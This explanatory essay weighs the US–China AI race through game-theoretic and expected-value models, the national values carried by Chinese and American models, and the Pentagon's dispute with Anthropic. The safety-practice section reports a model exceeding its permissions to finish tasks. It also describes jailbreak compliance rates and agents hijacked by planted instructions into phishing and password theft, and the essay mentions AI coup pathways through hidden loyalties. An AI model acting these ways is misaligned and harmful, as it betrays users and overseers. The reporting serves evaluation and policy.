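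Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines, and AGI would not be allowed until its makers showed that they could control it. He expects both governments to do this without a treaty, because neither the CCP nor Washington wants a domestic company to build something that overthrows it. Readers objected that his definition takes control for granted, since nobody yet knows which general-purpose assistants people can control. They also pointed out that a government could hold consumer products to strict standards while its army secretly built AGI. Self-interest would not be enough in that case, and each country would need a way to check on the other.

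### How racing can defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They grant the main assumption behind a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and ask what else follows from it.

Racing creates a danger of war. If China expects an American project to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it has a reason to attack the project's data centres first. It might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but then the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's "eternal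 1991" and his aim of military superiority as reasons for Beijing to worry, so Americans may add to the danger when they make the value-based argument in public.

Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three risks, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. They say AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway. But they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that anyone would attack an AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly.

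Such speed also makes AI systems harder to control. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump in capability is likely to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that such a jump leaves the least time to check whether control methods still work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, because a developer in a race can't easily stop when a test goes badly.

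The most awkward consequence for the value-based argument is that winning the race could undermine democracy in America. The people who controlled the system, whether in a company, a government project or a security agency, would quickly and secretly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists ways AI could help someone stage a coup, including systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, and none of them requires a one-party state. Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be better than a Chinese-led one if the United States stayed democratic, but they think winning a race would probably end American democracy. They give no figure for this probability, and their claim seems too strong for a race closely supervised by Congress and the courts, but a secret crash programme would have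 little such supervision.

These arguments count more against a crash programme than against export controls. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Amodei told Schneider that he would rather hold China back than speed up, but his entente proposal included "scaling quickly", which Tegmark reads as racing.

The papers are also less independent than they look, so their agreement is weak evidence in itself. Leonard Dung co-wrote three of them, and two of Roussel's co-authors work at Tegmark's institute.

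### When a country should hold back

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which two countries can end up in a race even though both would be better off without one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to one of the countries.

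| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. To reflect the dangers, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. That makes the race less attractive but doesn't change the game, since a country still does best by racing while the other waits. Whether racing is the best choice depends on the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (bottom row) put this well below the value of mutual restraint, because a lone racer could still start a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy.

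If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, their numbers favour restraint when

10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above one in nine. So if they are right about how bad a race would be, a little trust is enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above one in two.

Roussel and colleagues built a model in which circumstances determine which of these games governments face. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both governments pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less than losing. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. In between, there is sometimes a trust dilemma, and sometimes the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

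The result for level rivals supports Anthropic's claim that a close race is dangerous. But the case in which only the leader pauses is a problem for the plan to use a large lead for safety work, because falling behind may tempt China to take risks that the United States chose to avoid. In the model, a pause is also possible under more conditions when the loser still shares in the benefits, which is another reason to make second place tolerable.

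### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula can weigh the danger of a race against the value gap:

Expected value = (1 − *c*) × [*q* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × *V*]

Here *c* is the chance that people lose control of AI, *q* is the chance that the United States leads if people stay in control, and *U* and *V* are the values of a US-led and a China-led future. Loss of control has a value of zero, and *U* is set at 100. All the numbers are invented and are useful only for finding out which disagreements matter.

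| Policy | *q* | *c* | Value if *V* = 60 | Value if *V* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0.6 | 0.1 | 75.6 | 82.8 |
| Race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| Cooperation on safety | 0.6 | 0.05 | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| Holding China back, with no added danger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86.4 | 88.2 |

Racing is slightly better than not racing when *V* is 60, because the higher chance of an American lead outweighs the extra danger, but it is worse when *V* is 80. The two are equal when *V* is about 64, so racing is better only if a China-led future is worth at least a third less than an American one. Cooperation that cuts the chance of losing control to 5% is better than racing in both columns, and would be for any *V* above 50.

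Tegmark's position corresponds to a very high *c*. Even if a China-led future is worth nothing, and so is no better than extinction, racing beats not racing only if the chance of losing control in a race is below 40%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can reject racing without settling the argument about the CCP.

The bottom row of the table is roughly what Amodei hopes chip controls can achieve, and it is the best result in both columns. His critics would dispute the figure for *c*, since they expect chip controls to make China race harder and cooperate less. With *V* at 60, chip controls remain better than cooperation until they raise the chance of losing control of AI above about 17%. With *V* at 80, the limit is about 11%, so even a small Chinese reaction could make cooperation the better option.

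The formula omits war and the danger to American democracy. With *V* at 60, racing is ahead by only 1.2 points, so either could change the answer. Racing would fall behind if it added a 2% chance of a war as bad as extinction, or if it lowered the worth of an American-led future from 100 to 98. If *V* were zero, racing would be ahead by 18 points, and neither change would reverse that.

### How large the value gap is

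A few decades of oppression would be terrible for the people who lived through them, but would hardly reduce the value of a very long future by a third. So to justify a race in the illustration, an advocate usually has to argue that Chinese leadership might lead to permanent tyranny.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined that possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian regimes have so far either lost wars or softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. People living under them could also see from freer countries abroad that a different life was possible. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology might solve its problem of succession. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

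In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make much longer lock-in technically possible. A ruler could store a detailed record of his values, and AI systems could keep many copies and compare them to correct errors. The same systems could run the army, the police and the civil service, and unlike human officials they would not grow old or change their minds. If no outside power could defeat it, such a regime might last for millions of years.

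The lock-in argument is a good answer to the claim that regimes always change, because the past causes of change all worked through people. But it shows only that lock-in is possible. The CCP would also have to want it and gain enough power over other countries to impose it, and a lead of a few months falls far short of world government. The technology would work just as well for an American dictator, so lock-in adds to the value gap between American and Chinese leadership only to the extent that the risk of it differs between the two countries.

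Suppose that a China-led future is worth 95 if the oppression eventually ends and zero if it never does. Racing then beats not racing only if the chance of permanent tyranny under Chinese leadership is above about one in three. If American leadership has a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, that threshold rises to about 39%. Both thresholds are far above Caplan's 5%, so an advocate of racing needs to explain why the danger is now so much greater, although Caplan was estimating something different and wrote before anyone had built systems like today's.

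A reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out that a government can use AI to make its rule permanent only if it controls the AI. The chance of lasting tyranny is therefore the chance that people keep control of AI multiplied by the chance of tyranny if they do. So the more likely someone thinks a loss of control is, the less they should worry about a permanent Chinese dictatorship.

The answer also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion might destroy the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that similar thinking could lead officials to accept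 a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Schmidt, the former Google chief, had made the value-based argument in 2021.

Katzke and Futerman show how a government could accept such a risk. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. This calculation makes sense for a government that cares only about its own survival. But the value-based argument is about the good of the world, so its advocates can use the calculation only if they believe that a world under Chinese domination would be no better than a world without people. Some might say so of a permanent and exceptionally cruel tyranny, but it is much harder to say of China as it is today.

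### If China will not stop

Tegmark told a reader that even people who fear tyranny more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, because both countries could keep improving AI they do control, and nuclear deterrence would still protect each from the other. This argument works if China also holds back, but if it doesn't, American restraint may lower *q* without lowering *c*. With *q* at 0.6 and *c* still at 0.2, the expected value falls to 67.2 when *V* is 60, against 76.8 for racing. When restraint lowers only *q*, racing is better for any value gap, however small.

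The best reply to Tegmark is that China may race whatever the United States does, and several of his critics accept part of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible because each country's conduct affects the other's. One reader asked Tegmark what the United States should do if China plainly refused to cooperate. He replied that each government would avoid uncontrollable AGI for its own sake once it understood the danger, and that a disinformation campaign had so far kept leaders from understanding it. That doesn't settle what the United States should do if China's leaders disagree with him. China's own proposals give some evidence of what they intend.

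One-sided restraint could still reduce the danger somewhat. American companies build the most capable systems, so an early accident would be less likely if they took more care. Rendall and colleagues add that no state wants its rivals to lose control of AI, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about safety. In the illustration, though, with *V* at 60, restraint beats racing only if it cuts the chance of losing control from 20% to below 9%. With *V* at 80, the chance has to fall below 15%, which one country might manage on its own.

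An agreement would be better than restraint by one side, if each side could verify the other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman think the checks need not be perfect. A project to build superintelligence would require enormous data centres visible to satellites, and whistleblowers and outside auditors could fill some of the gaps. Rendall and colleagues warn that these checks may not keep working, because better algorithms could eventually let developers make do with widely available hardware.

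The value gap affects how much risk of cheating an American should accept. Suppose China might secretly break an agreement, which would cut the chance of an American lead to 0.3 and raise the chance of losing control to 0.2. Cooperation is then better than racing only if the chance of successful cheating is below about 14% when *V* is 60, or about 48% when *V* is 80. Two Americans who equally fear losing control of AI could therefore disagree about the same treaty, because the one who thinks worse of the CCP would need much stricter inspections before signing it.

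## Whether Chinese and American models carry national values

The difference between American and Chinese political values matters only if the leading country's values reach other people, which might happen through its AI systems, for example. If a Chinese lead would spread software that repeats the CCP's positions to offices and schools around the world, that is a reason to want an American lead. Researchers can test whether models express different national values more directly than they can test most claims in the debate, because they can ask models from both countries the same question and compare the answers.

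People who say that a model has "Chinese values" may mean censorship, moral outlook or safety practice. Censorship covers what a model refuses to discuss or leaves out, and the official claims it substitutes for facts. Moral outlook is what its answers treat as good or bad, whichever country's politics they concern. Safety practice is how well the developer has tested the model and stopped it from helping criminals. A model can refuse both to discuss the Tiananmen massacre and to help build a biological weapon, or it can refuse neither, so evidence about censorship is of little use in judging safety.

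### How values get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and opinions common in that text tend to turn up in its answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Waight and colleagues, who found state-controlled media in such collections. Training on this media can make a model describe that state's leaders and institutions more favourably. This can happen without anyone intending it, and as easily to an American model as to a Chinese one.

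Next, people rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The raters follow company rules about which answers to prefer. The company can also add standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or run a separate filter that blocks certain questions and answers. Governments influence models mostly through these company rules.

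Liu and colleagues point out that it matters whether a restriction is applied by a filter on a company's servers or learned in training. A filter affects only people who use that company's service, while a learned restriction is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and is copied with them. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, so the restrictions in their weights can reach users outside China.

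### What the two governments require

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several ministries issued in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, translates the first requirement of Article 4 as "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The official list of twelve values includes democracy, freedom and the rule of law as well as patriotism, so the phrase alone gives a developer little guidance. The bans that follow are more specific. The first, in the law firm Sidley's translation, are on inciting "subversion of state power" and the overthrow of the socialist system. A model open to the public must also pass a state security review, according to an East Asia Forum article summarised in The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*.

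The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not prevent a Chinese company from training an uncensored model and selling it only abroad. Foreign users of Chinese models still encounter some censorship, probably because training one model for both markets is cheaper and politically safer.

The nearest American counterpart is President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only government purchases, so an American company that ignores it may lose federal contracts but can still offer its model to the public, while a Chinese company that ignores Article 4 cannot lawfully offer its chatbot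 to the Chinese public. Drexel's remark that the United States has no similar effort is mostly right, but the federal government now uses its buying power to influence the politics of models.

### Censorship in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known official comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One benchmark measured censorship with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American ones.

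Most of DeepSeek V3.1's answers, even in Chinese, did not match misleading CCP talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the model matched them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls, and it describes itself as helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". These ties give CAISI a motive to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. But it sometimes publishes results that favour them. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

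Other evaluators have confirmed one of CAISI's main findings, that censorship depends heavily on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported how current models answered hundreds of open-ended political questions from the evaluation company Vals AI. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in Chinese models. Models also generally gave less pro-China answers when told they were working for a company in the United States.

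These results suggest that a model's answers depend on clues about who is asking. If so, the lean is strongest for readers of Chinese, most of whom already live under CCP rule, and weaker for foreign users, who are the main concern of the value-based argument. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with over 100 prompts, gave almost identical refusals and official answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The results may differ because a chatbot's own filters work the same way in every language, while someone who runs the downloaded weights avoids them.

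Estimates of how much Chinese models censor also depend on what researchers count. The East Asia Forum article says that R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. But *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. Most of the suppression was in how the answers were worded. DeepSeek's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final answer often differed from that reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act. Users may not notice that such an answer is incomplete, as they would with a refusal.

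Western models also omit political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from every region, mostly suited to the developer's home audience.

### An experiment that changes only the country

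Refusal rates are hard to compare between countries because some models refuse many requests of every kind. Liu and colleagues tried to separate political caution from general caution by giving four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests.

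That result could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", and about 17 of them produce a gap at least as large (*p* = 0.243). Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, shrinks the gap to −0.9 points. The political requests also came from a set about rigging elections, planning coups and building surveillance states. A model that refuses to help with those is not spreading authoritarian values, so a higher refusal rate on this test would not count against China.

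In their next, much more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the setting and the word for the government. Different versions of a request named Chinese cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, foreign cities such as Washington and Atlanta, or invented towns. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, and treated foreign and invented settings about equally.

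The experiment also compared requests for help expressing an opinion, such as a statement criticising a policy, with requests for help organising people, such as a petition campaign. Chinese models refused the organising requests more often, even when the campaign supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often leave harsh criticism alone but remove posts that could help people organise. The match suggests that Chinese models carry a specific political priority to prevent organised action in China. The experiment can't show whether this priority comes from law, training data or company policy.

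The result partly supports the transmission premise and partly weakens it. Chinese models do carry something distinctive of one-party rule, but it is mostly about protecting that rule within China. They are less likely to refuse an American who wants help with a petition in Atlanta than someone who wants the same help in Shanghai.

Some of the restrictions do affect people elsewhere. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a think tank on Asian affairs, describes models that recited China's official positions when asked about human rights, opposition or minorities in another country. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on a subject the CCP considers sensitive. Such flaws would matter even to a customer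 with no interest in Chinese politics.

### Moral outlook

Testing whether models differ in what they treat as good or bad requires questions about more than China. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to "Tell me about" each of 3,991 political figures from recent world history, in each of the six UN languages the model supported. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This is closer to normal use than a questionnaire about political opinions, to which models give inconsistent answers. However, each model grades its own text, so some of the differences may come from the grading.

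Buyl and colleagues then tagged the people with ideological positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, and compared the average scores. The pattern that explained most of the variation (54.7%) ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, with models prompted in Western languages at the progressive end. Another pattern, which ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power, explained 11.3%, so attitudes to China were a fairly small part of how the models differed.

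The contrast was sharpest between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. The Chinese models' high ratings of foreign autocrats are the best evidence in the study that these models have a political outlook and not just a list of forbidden subjects. But the two groups differ in prompt language as well as country of origin, so the comparison overstates the effect of origin alone.

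Models from the same country also disagreed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model was more pro-China than Alibaba's Qwen, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to Baidu's focus on the domestic market. Someone who wants AI to spread American values therefore has to specify which company's values they mean.

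The models in that study are now about two years old, but Ozerov found a similar overlap in October 2026. The six most pro-China models in his ranking were all Chinese, yet Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked next to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. Ozerov's measure itself reflects a political viewpoint, since an answer can count as pro-China for describing the Chinese government positively by the standards of a Western liberal democracy. The measure could therefore penalise a true statement for being favourable.

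Buyl and colleagues doubt that political neutrality can be defined, so they don't offer their results as proof of bias. They warn that laws enforcing neutrality could be abused, since whoever holds power decides what counts as neutral. They wrote before Trump's order, but the warning applies to it as well as to Article 4. They prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices, and a market with many competing models.

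### Safety practice

The most quoted figure from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation concerns security, not politics. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

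Anthropic repeated the 94% figure in its 2028 paper, but the figure is a poor guide to the newest Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It did less well on requests that didn't sound malicious. It never refused to develop a working software attack in 10 test tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

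Some Chinese developers have not improved. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not block work on software attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. British involvement makes this finding harder to dismiss as American propaganda. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 approached or matched the leading closed models in several areas of safety, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. It also found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of staying within its permissions, a fault American models have also shown.

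Chinese companies publish little about their safety tests. Anthropic found that only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A newer count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release.

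The two counts can't show a trend, because Anthropic counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figures for American companies, though the largest publish safety reports with some major models. And a company may test its models without publishing the results. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's reported results don't name the model.

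Chinese law is a simpler explanation for weak safeguards in Chinese models than Chinese political values are. The binding rules concern content and effects on users, and according to SemiAnalysis they don't require frontier developers to assess dangerous capabilities or publish what they find. A developer short of time and computing power will do the required work first. Beijing could change the rules without changing its form of government, and its latest AI safety framework already names the relevant dangers, including models that deceive evaluators or get around safety controls.

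### Whether retraining removes the values

An American company that downloads a Chinese model can try to train the censorship out, for example by distilling the model into a new "student". The news site Semafor described a test of this by CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, in Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model wrote that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, but a student distilled from it wrote that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

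CTGT profits if customers believe this. A study by Naseh and colleagues, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found instead that R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Both results can be right, because a distilled model learns mostly from the examples its trainers choose, which may or may not include political ones. Ozerov tested versions of Qwen that other developers had retrained and found that some were less pro-China than the original, but the old lean could still "creep out".

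Retraining can therefore reduce censorship, but a buyer has to test the result. If attitudes pass from teacher model to student model, Chinese companies that distil American models may be importing some American attitudes along with the abilities.

CAISI warns that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, including its refusal to help with an attack. Because users can change an open Chinese model, it is less of a worry than a closed one as a carrier of CCP values, but more of a worry as a tool for criminals.

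### Whether users adopt a model's values

All these experiments measure what models write, but not whether it changes what readers believe. Someone could use a Chinese model to write software for years without asking it about Taiwan. Influence is more likely to come from small choices that nobody checks. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, carry out routine tasks using official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. A company that publishes such text takes a position on Taiwan without meaning to. Buyl and colleagues worry that one dominant model could shift the political balance of everything written in a language.

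Adoption figures give a rough idea of how many people are exposed to these models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. But downloads of its consumer app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, according to the East Asia Forum article. The article says that many users and governments distrust Chinese models because of their censorship, though newer competitors could also explain the fall. Foreign users can switch models, which people in China often can't.

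DeepSeek's early growth supports Drexel's point that cheap Chinese models can spread even while the United States is ahead. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but even a two-year gap would not stop a school in Kenya from choosing a free model that was good enough. The United States would better limit the spread of Chinese censorship by offering cheap open models of its own, which doesn't require a lead of any particular size.

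### Political content in safety standards

In the Just Security article, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy calls for standards that would define a trustworthy model. They would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The author says CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit that description, since the model was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese but less censored in English. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no censorship results.

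A combined standard makes sense for an American agency deciding what to buy, since the agency has reason to avoid both propaganda and weak security, but it would be a bad basis for safety cooperation. A Chinese company would need one model to satisfy Article 4 on the mainland and another to pass the American test, and Beijing would see the test as an attack on its political system. Chinese officials have no such reason to reject a jailbreak test, which covers dangers that their own framework lists. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which covers capabilities, security and safeguards, is already close to one that Chinese testers could repeat without taking a position on politics.

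## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If the United States should lead in AI so that democratic values govern it, it matters how the American government wants to use AI. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift its last two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work. Anthropic was already suing the US government when it published its 2028 paper in May, which argues that democracies should lead in AI.

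### The demand and the refusal

Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human.

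In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that mass surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current AI was too unreliable to run them, though he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence.

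The Pentagon did not say that it planned either use, and an official denied that its demands had anything to do with them. It held that a supplier should not decide which lawful things the military may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. This was a reasonable complaint, since no commander would want to phone a contractor in the middle of an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in military operations beyond the two limits. The company also could not enforce the limits technically, because it can't see what the military asks Claude or switch the model off.

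### How the government responded

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the new terms. He said that otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

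On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He wrote that the company's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

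Michael gave the official reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What the courts decided

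Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
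| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No, it was acting on a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon's ban lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. By then the government's lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it, and that officials were still discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

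The appeals court read the law more broadly. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes.

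The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because they drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time, while the appeals court gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The Pentagon's ban remains in force, though it does not cover the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) reported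 in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

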